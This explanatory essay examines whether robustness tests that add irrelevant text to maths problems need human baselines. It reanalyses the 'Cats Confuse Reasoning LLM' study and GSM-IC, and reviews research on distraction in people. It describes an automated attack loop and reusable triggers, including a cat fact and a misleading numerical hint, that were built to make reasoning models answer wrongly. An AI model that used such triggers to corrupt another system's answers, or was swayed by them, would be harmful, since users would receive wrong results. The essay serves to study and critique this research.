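# Human baselines in adversarial robustness tests of language models

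## The dispute and the terms it uses

A robustness test checks whether a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, still answers a question correctly after someone has changed the question in a way that should not affect the answer. Testers misspell words, rephrase sentences or add irrelevant material, and count how many more answers the model gets wrong. Those who add material often assume that a person would ignore it, but few of them have given people the same questions.

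*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) made that assumption a subject of public argument. The researchers added short irrelevant sentences, such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives," to mathematics problems. They gave these to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They reported that such additions could triple the errors of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. They wrote that the added sentences were unrelated to the problems, so "humans ignore them when instructed to solve the problem." They had not given the test to any humans, and that statement has no citation.

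In a July 2025 thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, copied on the site frontpage, one commenter quoted the cat paper's line about humans and replied, "I would have insisted on a human control group." Others found it obvious that a remark about cats would not confuse most adults. A human comparison was still missing from *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026), which borrowed its ways of cluttering a question from research on human learners but tested only models. It listed a matched human study as future work. Zou also co-wrote the cat paper.

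The exchange mixes three questions. The first is whether a study of this kind should include human test-takers at all. The second is what their score would measure, given that people and models take the test under such different conditions. The third is whether added text disrupts people or models more. Answering one question does not settle the others, so someone may think that the claim about people needed evidence and still expect people to beat the models.

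### Robustness, and what makes a test adversarial

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness in a way that covers most of this work. The original question is x, its correct answer is y, and the model's answer is f(x). The tester replaces x with a changed question x′, whose correct answer is y′. The model's robust accuracy is the share of changed questions for which f(x′) = y′. A test with added text is the special case in which y′ = y, because the addition does not change the correct answer. The clean question is the version without the added text, and the altered question is the version with it. A distractor is added text that has no bearing on the correct answer.

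Preserving the answer is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a robust model as one whose output stays consistent when the wording changes but the core meaning does not, as with typos and paraphrases. Distractors do not fit this description very well because they add meaning without changing the answer, as when a fact about cats follows a probability problem. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish preserving the answer from preserving the meaning. The right check for a distractor is whether the answer has changed, not whether people think the clean and altered texts mean the same thing.

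Some tests deliberately change the correct answer. If a tester changes twelve coin flips to thirteen, a robust model should change its answer too. A model that ignored everything after the first sentence of a question might do very well when distractors come at the end but fail this kind of test badly, so ignoring text doesn't by itself make a model robust.

A robustness test is adversarial when someone has searched for the change because it makes the model fail. Random typos are not adversarial, however much damage they do. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the difference a mathematical form. Adversarial robustness is

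1 − sup Risk(a, f), taken over all attacks a in a permitted family,

where an attack is any rule for turning a legitimate question into a potentially harmful one, and "sup" picks out the attack with the highest risk. Stability, the other notion in that work, is how little the model's distribution of answers shifts under small changes to the input. A model could be stable under almost every sentence one might append and still score poorly on adversarial robustness, because a single sentence among thousands breaks it.

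Rajeev and colleagues ran an automatic search of this sort against a cheaper model and kept the additions that worked on many different questions. A reusable distractor found this way is called a trigger. The cat fact therefore reached the final test because it had led a language model to answer incorrectly. Nobody ran a corresponding search for sentences that lead people to answer incorrectly, and even a perfectly fair human test on the same triggers would not remove that asymmetry.

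### Four kinds of added material

"Irrelevant text" covers additions that could interfere with a test-taker in different ways. The table shows four kinds, each added to the problem "I have four apples and give away one; how many apples do I have?" The answer is 3 in every case.

| Kind of added material | Example | Possible route to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic trivia | "Cats use their tails to balance." | Lost concentration; there is nothing to calculate with |
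| On-topic but unneeded numbers | "I also have two cats." | 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 |
| Misleading hint at the answer | "Could the answer be around 5?" | Settling on 5, or doubting 3 |
| Misleading instruction or familiar form | "Add up all the numbers in the text." | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The apples and the first two additions are adapted from an example in the Hacker News thread on frontpage. The example's author thought that the unneeded number at least seems relevant, but that the trivia would not confuse most people.

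As an example for trivia, Rajeev and colleagues give a problem about the chance of getting at least ten heads in twelve flips of a fair coin if the first two flips are heads. The correct answer is 7/128. With the cat fact appended, DeepSeek V3, the cheaper model in their search, answered 7/32.

Unneeded numbers are more closely related to the problem than stray remarks are. The benchmark in *DAGGER* (2026), built on Bengali mathematics problems, adds quantities of the same kind of object that the question asks about, but attached to other people or places. Its design assumes that a test-taker cannot rule out such sentences by their surface, as one could with a stray remark. The subject of a sentence does not determine whether it is a stray remark or an unneeded number. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reproduces a problem that begins with a cat and a dog, so the animals are on-topic, and adds a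 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148.

A misleading hint directly proposes an answer. DeepSeek R1 correctly answered 61 to a triangle problem in the cat paper. When the researchers added "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", the model reached contradictions in its working, wrote that the problem suggested something near 175, and answered 175. A commenter in the Tildes forum thread *Cats confuse reasoning LLM* was sure that this hint would raise people's error rates on some problems and wanted the same test run with the fun facts.

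A misleading instruction tells the test-taker to do something other than solve the problem. A familiar form adds no sentence, but its wording recalls a well-known puzzle whose remembered answer is wrong here. "Which is heavier, one pound of bricks or two pounds of feathers?" tempts anyone who knows the usual version to reply that they weigh the same. The clean question would make the same comparison in plain, unfamiliar words. Instructions and familiar forms belong together because both let the test-taker respond without working out the problem, either by obeying the instruction or by reciting the remembered answer. Instructions also make it less clear that the correct answer is unchanged. Someone who reads "Add up all the numbers in the text" and replies 5 has arguably followed the last instruction given.

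The borders between these kinds of addition are not sharp. Another trigger in the cat paper is advice to save at least 20% of earnings for future investments. This is off-topic after a calculus problem, but it almost counts as an unneeded number after a problem about a shop's monthly revenue, where the researchers also used it. The kind therefore depends on both the addition and the question, so researchers who append one sentence to many questions may mix kinds without intending to.

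Some evidence suggests that the division reflects a real difference, at least in models. Rajeev and colleagues found the numerical hint more damaging than the trivia or the general advice. Gupta and colleagues found that extra material hurt models most when it overlapped with what they needed for the answer, such as by suggesting a competing rule. Neither result concerns people. An experiment in which schoolchildren add up every number they see would be poor evidence of how adults treat trivia about cats' sleep.

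### Checking a question and being tested on it

A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on a test that a model also takes. The group must be described because "humans score 90%" means little unless one knows which humans were tested. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for judging AI benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if a benchmark reports human performance and how it was measured, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks for the number of participants, the resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences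 between people and models reliably.

Even a well-documented human baseline doesn't measure distraction if people answer only the clean questions. Their score then shows only how hard those questions are. Comparing the drop in human accuracy with the model's requires a matched human baseline, in which people answer the same clean and altered questions as the model, under conditions as alike as possible.

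Many robustness studies use people for human validation, which is different from a baseline. In human validation, people check that an altered question still has the same answer. To validate the coin problem, a researcher shows a mathematician both versions and asks directly whether the sentence about cats affects the probability. The answer is 7/128 either way, so the item passes. For a matched baseline, the researcher would give the plain version to one group of people and the version with cats to a comparable group, without pointing out the addition to anyone, and count the correct answers in each. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 people solve the plain version and 52 of 100 solve the other. The altered item is still valid because its answer has not changed, but people were worse at finding that answer when they had to ignore the added sentence while solving the problem.

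Rajeev and colleagues manually checked altered problems that DeepSeek R1 had got wrong. They found that 60% were consistent with the original problem, and they solved the altered problems themselves to compare answers. People did therefore solve altered questions, but they knew where the alteration was and why it had been made, and nobody measured their accuracy against a clean condition.

Validation matters because the 40% that failed it would otherwise have counted as errors by the model. In one of the paper's printed examples, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's, so Bob weighs 160 pounds. The paper lists 171.43 as the model's answer before the hint and 160 as its answer after. Either the two values are in the wrong order or the hint did no harm in that instance.

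Other studies have worded the validation question differently. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), judges rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether an alteration preserved meaning. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people assessed more than 3,000 texts, both originals and versions altered by nine attack methods. The survey found that some alterations changed what readers understood, in which case a changed answer from the model is not a sign of weakness. A survey of this design does not measure how often people would answer incorrectly when the alteration left the correct answer unchanged.

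The hardest case to classify is a validation that looks like a baseline. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), workers labelled both original texts and versions with some words replaced. On IMDB film reviews, their accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered versions, which the paper presents as a sign that the alterations mostly preserved content and sentiment. The figure cannot safely be read as a small distraction effect in people, because it measures the majority vote of five workers. Majority voting is a sensible way to establish the right label, but it hides individual errors. If each worker's error rate on a two-way choice rose from 5% to 10%, and the workers erred independently, the majority's error rate would rise only from about 0.1% to 0.9%.

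### Stating the size of the effect

Two measures recur, each for one group of test-takers at a time. The distraction effect is accuracy on clean questions minus accuracy on altered ones. The relative error increase is the error rate on altered questions divided by the error rate on clean ones. With the figures that Rajeev and colleagues give for DeepSeek R1, 1.5% errors without triggers and 4.5% with them, the arithmetic is:

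Distraction effect: 98.5% − 95.5% = 3 percentage points.

Relative error increase: 4.5% ÷ 1.5% = 3.

The 4.5% counts a failure if any of three triggers produced one, so these figures are better as an illustration of the formulas than as a measure of the cat fact's effect. A ratio of 3 needs careful wording because it means the altered error rate is 300% of the clean one, an increase of 200%. In their abstract, Rajeev and colleagues report an increase of more than 300%.

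The phrase "attack success rate" causes similar confusion. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, it is the percentage of inputs for which an attack finds an alteration that works. In the main results table of the cat paper, it is the relative error increase, expressed as a multiple of the ordinary error rate. A reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge how often the model failed. Even when the terms are clear, the distraction effect and the relative error increase can rank people and models in opposite orders if their clean error rates differ, so anyone who claims that one suffers more has to state which measure they used.

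## Tests of distraction run on models alone

Two years before the cat paper, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) started from the opposite view of people. It cited psychology studies from 1979 to 2002 in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults. It introduced GSM-IC, a test of the same weakness in models, but reported no human scores on it.

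### One extra sentence in a school problem

GSM-IC takes its problems from GSM8K, a large set of grade-school word problems. Shi and colleagues picked 100 problems that took two to seven steps and that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They then used a template to insert one sentence just before the final question. They independently varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it named someone connected with a character in the problem, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of the numbers already there. A problem about Jeanne's fairground tickets might gain a sentence about how far her neighbour rides to the bus station, or about somebody's shoe size. This produced 58,052 altered questions, and the researchers used a random 4,000 of them. They checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and left the standard solution unchanged.

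That check doesn't guarantee that a sentence is easy to ignore. In the paper's opening example, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. According to the added sentence, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. He would then have been 12 when Jessica was 4, and 14 when Claire was born. The answer is still 24, but a careful person who worked this out might well suspect a misprint and recheck the rest of the problem.

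The models were code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two OpenAI systems from the GPT-3 family that are long out of date. The table gives results for code-davinci-002. "Worked example" means the prompt included one solved problem before the question. "Sub-questions" means the solved problem was first broken into smaller questions. "Program" means the model wrote a short Python program to get the answer, and "no example" means the prompt included only an instruction to think step by step. In the rows with voting, the model answered 20 times and the most common answer counted. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

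| Method | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Distraction effect (points) | Relative error increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 22.6 | 5.5 |
| Sub-questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 16.5 | 3.8 |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 28.6 | 2.7 |
| No example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| Worked example, voting | 96.0% | 88.1% | 7.9 | 3.0 |
| Sub-questions, voting | 99.0% | 93.4% | 5.6 | 6.6 |

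The two measures disagree sharply on sub-questions with voting, which has the smallest distraction effect in the table but the largest relative error increase. Its clean error rate is 1%, or one problem out of 100, so one more clean failure would have halved the ratio.

The clean scores also overstate the models' ability. With the worked example, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the 100 chosen problems but only 60.3% of an ordinary GSM8K development set, because the researchers had chosen problems already solved with at least one prompt. Almost any rewording would presumably have spoiled some of those successes, so part of the 22.6-point drop may come from changing the text at all. Testing harmless rewordings of about the same length would have shown how large that part is.

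Comparisons between kinds of added sentence are safer because they all use the same 100 problems. With the worked example, accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Accuracy was also lower when the sentence was about a relative or neighbour of a character than when it was about an unconnected person (68.3% against 76.6%). The size of the number in the sentence mattered less (70.2% against 74.6%). These results fit the distinction between stray trivia and on-topic numbers, although even the off-topic sentences in GSM-IC contain a number, unlike the cat fact.

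The errors also arose in different ways. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the model had to find her spending for a year, which is $48. The added sentence said that a neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With sub-questions, the model took ten months as Maria's interval and reached $960. With the worked example, it did not use the ten but still answered $96. Only the first error resembles the mistake of a pupil who thinks every number must be used.

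Shi and colleagues also reported a stricter score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model answers every altered version of it correctly. This score was 6% with the worked example and 18% with sub-questions. Both are very low, but they should not be compared with an assumed human score of 100%, because the measure penalizes occasional slips heavily. The 4,000 altered questions come to about 40 per problem, so a person who made a random mistake on 2% of questions would answer all 40 versions of a problem correctly only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰), even if nothing distracted them. The models did much worse than that, and their low accuracy on single questions shows the weakness regardless of the stricter score.

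Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy with the worked example from 72.4% to 77.8%. Showing it a solved problem that contained a distractor raised accuracy to 76.8%. For 99.7% of questions, at least one of the 20 answers the model generated for the vote was correct. So the models could usually produce the right answer, but the added sentence made them less likely to give it as their final answer. Shi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models had "fundamental weaknesses" in identifying relevant information. That may be right, but the evidence they cite at the start suggests that some people share the weakness, and a test run only on models cannot show whether it is greater in models or in people.

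### When the extra detail might matter

The best-known example of a distractor in mathematics comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Shahrokhi and colleagues, 2024). Its NoOp set adds a seemingly relevant clause to a school math problem without changing the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The intended answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the models in the study, such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure does not describe current ones.

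A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so 190 is the better answer. But there is some reason to use the clause about size, unlike a remark about cats. The word "but" usually introduces an exception, and a writer normally has a reason to mention that five fruits are undersized. A reader might suppose that Oliver threw them away. Someone who answers 185 has misjudged what the writer meant, which is a different mistake from losing track of the sum.

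Researchers who study irrelevant text can themselves disagree with a careful reader about which information is relevant. Shi and colleagues extended their work to DROP, a set of questions about longer passages, and printed a worked solution about an American football game. The question asks for the combined length of the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass. The passage has touchdown runs of 27 and 11 yards, a fumble returned 9 yards for a touchdown, and a 12-yard touchdown pass. The printed solution counts the fumble return as a run and gets 9 + 12 = 21. A football fan who distinguishes returns from runs would leave it out and get 11 + 12 = 23. Whether the fan ignored relevant information or the solution used irrelevant information depends on whether a fumble return counts as a run.

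Items like the kiwi problem therefore need to be tested on readers who don't know the intended answer before they are used to compare people with models. If a fair share of those readers say that 185 is reasonable, the item measures interpretation as much as distraction. The item could still be useful, but an answer of 185 from a model would no longer show that the model reasons less well than a person.

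### How the search found the cat fact

The cat fact has no such ambiguity, and its trouble lies in the statistics. Rajeev and colleagues began with 2,000 mathematics problems and discarded 382 that DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly. For each of the remaining 1,618 they ran a loop with three parts:

1. An attacker, OpenAI's GPT-4o, received the problem, its correct answer and a record of earlier failed attempts, and wrote some text to place before or after the problem. It then criticised and revised its own version to keep the problem's meaning intact.
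2. A proxy, DeepSeek V3, answered the altered problem. It stood in for DeepSeek R1, which was slower and more expensive to run.
3. A judge, another language model, compared the proxy's answer with the correct one. If the answer was right, the attacker tried again, up to 20 times.

The attacker's instructions were to make changes that would "increase the likelihood of misinterpretation" while leaving the problem solvable. The examples in them included a false suggestion ("The answer is 4, right?") and a remark that an equation with one solution has a few. Some pupils would surely hesitate over these. The search did not filter out additions likely to mislead people, as long as they left the mathematics unchanged.

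The loop produced a wrong answer from V3 on 574 of the 1,618 problems, or 35%. With 20 attempts per problem, a good part of that could be chance. If V3 had an independent 2% chance of error on each attempt, regardless of the added text, it would give at least one wrong answer on 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of the problems. Real errors are not independent, because they occur more often on hard problems, so chance probably explains fewer of the failures than this. Rajeev and colleagues do not report a parallel search with harmless additions, which would separate chance errors from those caused by the added text.

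The researchers then tested transfer by giving the 574 successful alterations to R1, which answered 114 of them incorrectly, about 20%. Of the 60% that passed the manual check described earlier, about 80% were real errors, where R1's answer differed from the researchers' own solution. In the rest, R1 had apparently been right, and the automatic judge or the reference answer was wrong. If these shares hold for all 114, about 55 real errors remain, or just under 10% of the 574.

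That is still well above the 1.5% error rate that R1 later had on unaltered problems, which is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that text written for a particular problem can cause the model to make mistakes. V3 had already failed on these 574 problems, so they were probably harder than average, and the paper does not give R1's error rate on their unaltered versions.

The researchers chose three problem-independent additions from the surviving cases to use as triggers: the advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the cat fact, and the question of whether the answer could be around 175. The study became a test of reusable irrelevant text only at this point, so the 35% and 20% success rates do not measure how well these three triggers work on new problems.

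### Whether the errors really tripled

For the final test, Rajeev and colleagues drew 225 problems from nine sources and added each trigger to each problem. They tested R1 and a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had been trained on R1's output. The results below are error rates converted from multiples, and the smaller model's ordinary rate is calculated from its combined score.

| | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
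|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Trigger 1 | 2.6% (1.7×) | 5.5% (1.94×) |
| Trigger 2 | 1.5% (1.0×) | 3.5% (1.24×) |
| Trigger 3 | 3.0% (2.0×) | 3.5% (1.24×) |
| Any of the three | 4.5% (3.0×) | 8.0% (2.83×) |
| Three plain runs, if errors were independent | 4.4% | 8.2% |

The tripling comes from the row "any of the three", where the model had three chances to fail, whereas the baseline is an average for single runs. The last row, which is not in the paper, shows how often a model would fail at least once in three attempts at the unaltered problem if each attempt failed independently at the ordinary error rate. For R1 that is 1 − 0.985³, or about 4.4%, against a reported 4.5%. For the smaller model, the calculation gives slightly more than the rate reported with the triggers. On this assumption, having three chances would be enough to explain the whole tripling.

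The assumption of independence is too strong, however, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same few hard questions. If R1 failed exactly the same problems every time, three plain runs would still give 1.5%, and the tripling would be a real effect of the triggers. Failures under the three triggers did overlap a good deal. R1 would have failed at least once on 6.9% of problems if they were independent, and the smaller model on 12.0%, but the figures in the table are 4.5% and 8.0%. Failures in plain runs presumably overlap too, so the fair baseline for R1 is somewhere between 1.5% and 4.4%.

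A rough correction assumes that errors overlap across plain runs as much as they do across triggered ones. R1's baseline over three runs is then about 2.9%, and its error rate with triggers is about 1.6 times that baseline rather than three times. For the smaller model, the multiple falls to about 1.5. Averaging the three single-trigger multiples gives nearly the same figures. The data therefore support an increase of about half in the error rate better than a tripling. For R1, that increase is less than one percentage point.

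Rajeev and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their first version, from March 2025, that adding the cat fact to any problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But no single trigger in their results multiplied errors by more than 2.0 on either model. The results label the triggers only by number. If the numbers follow the order in which the paper introduces the three kinds, the cat fact is Trigger 2, which was the weakest on R1 and had no measurable effect there (1.0×). On the smaller model, it would have raised errors by about a quarter.

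That order is a guess, though a natural one. For R1, it fits the paper's remark that the question about 175 was the most effective trigger, since Trigger 3 was the most effective on that model. It doesn't fit for the smaller model, where Trigger 1 was the most effective. No assignment of the numbers makes one trigger the most effective on both models, although the paper describes the numerical hint as having the highest failure rates across all models. Whichever number refers to the sentence about cats, which gave the paper its name, the evidence for that trigger is much weaker than the combined score suggests.

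All of these results rest on very few failures. On 225 problems, an error rate of 4.5% is about ten problems and 1.5% is three or four. The paper also breaks errors down by the source of the problems. Those rates range from 0.5% to 2% in steps of half a percentage point and add up to exactly 8.0%, the smaller model's combined score, so each half point seems to represent one problem. A few more or fewer failures would noticeably change every multiple in the table, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

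The researchers also do not make clear how they pooled repeated runs. They describe running each plain and altered problem six times and averaging, but give the ordinary error rate as an average over ten runs per question. If a problem counted as a failure when any of three triggers succeeded in any of six runs, the model had 18 chances to fail on each problem, and independent errors at 1.5% would have produced a failure rate of about 24%. The reported rate is far lower, at 4.5%, so either the pooling worked differently or the failures were concentrated on very few problems. Rajeev and colleagues released the triggers with the models' responses, so readers may already be able to check. The most direct test is to run each plain problem as many times as the altered ones and score both sets by the same rule.

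### Longer answers and the July revision

Besides wrong answers, Rajeev and colleagues measured how often a trigger made a response much longer. R1's response grew to more than one and a half times its original length in 28.0% of cases and more than doubled in 16.2%. For example, the advice about saving lengthened R1's response to a calculus problem from 5,602 tokens (word fragments) to 11,291, and the question about 175 lengthened its response to the triangle problem from 2,346 to 16,420.

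The first version covers OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini only in this part and gives no error rates for them. Their responses more than doubled in length in 9.9% and 6.0% of cases, so the introduction's claim that responses double in length at least 16% of the time is true only of the two DeepSeek-based models. The paper also lacks a baseline for length. A reasoning model that answers the same plain question twice will often write answers of quite different lengths, and the paper does not report how often a second plain run was at least 50% longer than the first. The researchers may have picked the individual examples because they are striking.

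Response length matters for any comparison with people, because a distraction can slow someone down without making them less accurate. If a student spends half a minute wondering whether the cat fact is a trick and then answers correctly, a count of wrong answers would miss the distraction. The claim that people ignore the triggers covers time as well as accuracy.

The researchers revised the paper in July 2025. Eight days later Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, published a summary, *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, that describes a larger study than the first version. The researchers added the triggers to 1,000 problems from GSM8K and tested more models, including ordinary instruction-following ones such as Mistral and Phi-4. In some cases a model became up to 700% more likely to answer incorrectly. The larger sample addresses one objection to the first version,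 which had 225 problems and error rates for only two models.

The 700% figure needs the same caution as the tripling. GSM8K problems are easy for a strong model, so its ordinary error rate can be tiny. A hypothetical model whose error rate rose from 0.5% to 4% would be 700% more likely to fail, but would still answer 96 of 100 altered problems correctly. The largest relative increase among many models also tends to come from one whose baseline error rate happened to be low.

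The sample settings in the code that accompanies the paper, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, use 1,000 GSM8K problems and six runs for each trigger. A person has to review the generated sentences and choose the best. The program prints results for each trigger alongside the combined score, so a reader can avoid the three-chances problem. The sample settings also fix the tested model's temperature at zero, so that it picks the most probable next word nearly every time. Six runs would therefore largely repeat one another and show little of the model's ordinary variation. These settings are examples for users to change, and Rajeev and colleagues may have used different values in the paper.

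The revised study also tested defences. According to Weights & Biases, telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, much as Shi and colleagues had found with far weaker models two years earlier. Further training on altered problems made some models more robust, but triggers that had not appeared in the training still caused failures. The effect of the instruction matters to the claim about people, which assumed only that they were given the weaker instruction to solve the problem. People told to ignore unrelated statements would know that the test contained distractions, so their scores should be compared with those of models given the same instruction.

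## Experiments on distraction in people

Psychologists and education researchers measured how irrelevant material affects people decades before anyone tested its effect on language models. Some of their experiments found no detectable harm, while in others most of the adults answered incorrectly. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the extra material tempts a reader to do.

### Extra numbers in school word problems

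School word problems are the closest human counterpart to the GSM-IC test. *Word problems* (Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues, 2015) reviewed research on what makes such problems difficult and reported that irrelevant numbers or text led to more errors. The review does not give the size of the effect, but a later Dutch experiment suggests it can be small.

Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems on Language*, tested 444 pupils from third to sixth grade at seven schools. In one problem, 684 contestants start a cycling race and 248 drop out, and the pupil has to find how many finish. The altered version adds the irrelevant fact that the contestants came from 10 countries. Every pupil solved both kinds of problem, in two sittings about a week apart, and Hickendorff rotated the stories and numbers so that they didn't make either kind easier. The table shows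 the percentage of correct answers, first for problems that took one calculation and then for problems that took two.

| Grade | One step, clean | One step, altered | Two steps, clean | Two steps, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 35.1 | 24.7 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 65.1 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| 6 | 75.6 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 58.1 |
| All | 48.8 | 45.0 | 35.6 | 32.2 |

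Across all grades, the distraction effect was 3.8 percentage points for one-step problems and 3.4 for two-step problems, with relative error increases of 1.07 and 1.05. Neither the overall effect nor its variation between grades was statistically significant, and Hickendorff concluded that the extra number had not hindered the pupils.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Accuracy was lower with the extra number in all eight comparisons, although these are not independent results because the grades shared the same problems. The analysis allowed for some problems being harder than others, which makes a small effect hard to detect with only eight problems of each kind per pupil. When Hickendorff used the same method to compare one-step with two-step problems, using only the clean versions, even a gap of 13 points was not significant (p = 0.08). A real effect of three or four points could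 easily go undetected.

Hickendorff suggested that Dutch pupils may cope well because their lessons use a wide variety of realistic situations, so her result is weak evidence about children elsewhere. She also recommended testing more than one irrelevant number at a time. Her four-point difference is not directly comparable with the 22.6 points that code-davinci-002 lost on GSM-IC, because the pupils and the model answered different problems with different distractors.

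In *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems*, Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016) tested the language, memory and arithmetic of 701 American second-graders in the autumn, then gave them word problems with and without irrelevant information in the spring. According to Hickendorff's summary, non-verbal reasoning (the ability to spot patterns and rules without words) mattered particularly when a problem contained irrelevant information. The study was designed to predict which children would do well, so it is more useful for explaining distraction than for measuring it.

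Wang (2016) studied 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of difficulties in mathematics for the thesis *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, and found that the position of irrelevant information affected their performance. This matters for comparisons with models because GSM-IC puts its extra sentence before the final question, while the cat fact usually comes after the whole problem. A child who has already read the question may find it easier to tell that a later sentence is irrelevant.

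### The rule that every number counts

Daroczy and colleagues noted in a review that textbooks generally imply that every word problem has a solution and that every number in it is relevant. Pupils who learn this will use whatever numbers they see. The best-known demonstration is the "age of the captain" problem, which asks how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. In one study covered by the review, 76 of 97 first- and second-graders gave an answer based on the numbers.

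The captain problem shows that children will calculate when no calculation makes sense. This is a different failure from being unable to ignore a number in a problem they could otherwise solve. The captain problem is therefore not a distractor test, because it would still have no answer if the animals were removed. The children may also have been reasonable to answer, since an adult had set them the problem in a mathematics lesson and 36 is a plausible age for a captain.

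Hickendorff describes research by Lieven Verschaffel and others that found the same habit in problems that look less absurd. In one, Brian lives 17 km from school and Sylvia 8 km, and pupils have to work out how far apart they live. Experienced pupils tend to pick an operation and answer 17 − 8 = 9, without considering that the two might live on opposite sides of the school. To describe what these pupils have learned, Hickendorff quotes the phrase "the rules of the game of word problem solving".

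Adults still follow these rules to some extent, even after a warning. In *Can't help processing numbers with text*, Roth, Nuerk and colleagues (2025) gave 63 adults in Germany a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems and told them to say when a problem had no solution. In one unsolvable problem, Max owns 72 marbles, 26 fewer than Leon, and the question is how many marbles Max gives to Leon. Participants answered incorrectly in 35.0% of unsolvable trials and 11.5% of solvable ones.

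One story, set in a cinema, accounts for about a third of the failures on unsolvable problems. Participants gave the right response to only 7% of its unsolvable versions, and the researchers dropped it from their later analyses. Without that story, the failure rate on unsolvable problems is about 27%. This is still high for a group of mostly young adults, many recruited through a university, who knew that some problems could not be solved.

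If schooling teaches people to use every number, it can presumably also teach them to ignore irrelevant ones. A review by the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for assessing education research, describes lessons in which tutors asked children to identify the question, the information needed to answer it and any irrelevant information. The problems in the first five lessons had no irrelevant sentences, and those in the last five had four each. Children who have taken such a course may respond to a distractor very differently from children who have only used ordinary textbooks.

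### Adults who calculate when they need not

The largest effects in adults come from Lawson, Larrick and Soll's *When and why people perform mindless math* (2022). They ran three studies with 3,193 people recruited online and registered their analyses in advance. They use "mindless math" to mean doing an unnecessary calculation with the numbers in a problem.

In the first study, 1,794 people each answered one of three problems, with either easy or harder numbers:

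- Joey buys a pack of chips. Water costs $3, chips cost $1 and gum costs $2. How much did he spend in total?
- Billy has 4 pens and gives away 2 pencils. How many pens does he have left?
- A man packs 10 rolls of toilet paper. A box holds 5 rolls and a crate holds 2 boxes. How many boxes does he need?

The correct answers are $1, 4 pens and 2 boxes. The tempting wrong answers are $6, 2 pens and 1 (the number of crates). The harder versions changed only the numbers.

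| Problem | Correct, easy numbers | Correct, harder numbers | Tempting answer, easy numbers | Tempting answer, harder numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 73% | 58% | 23% | 37% |
| Pens | 90% | 72% | 10% | 27% |
| Toilet paper | 92% | 72% | 7% | 24% |

The tempting answer made up 91% of all errors, so very few people were simply careless or confused. People also gave it more often when the numbers were harder, even though Joey's and Billy's problems need no arithmetic. Adding $1.05, $0.75 and $1.70 to get $3.50 takes more work than reading off the price of the chips.

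Nobody received a clean question, which for Joey would mention only the chips and their price, so these figures don't measure the effect of distraction. The third study, with 797 people, had a comparison version in which Joey buys all three items and the sum is the correct answer. With the easiest prices, 98% of people solved this version and 66% solved the original. The two versions have different correct answers, but the 98% result shows that people could do the addition. If 98% would also solve the clean question, which seems a cautious guess, the distraction effect in the first study would be about 25 percentage points with easy prices and 40 with harder ones.

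These problems combine unneeded numbers with misleading wording, and the studies do not separate the two. The phrase "in total" in the question about Joey's spending normally implies more than one purchase, and the word "left" in the question about Billy's pens suggests that some have gone. Replacing "How much did he spend in total?" with "How much did he spend?" would be a simple way to find out how much the wording contributes.

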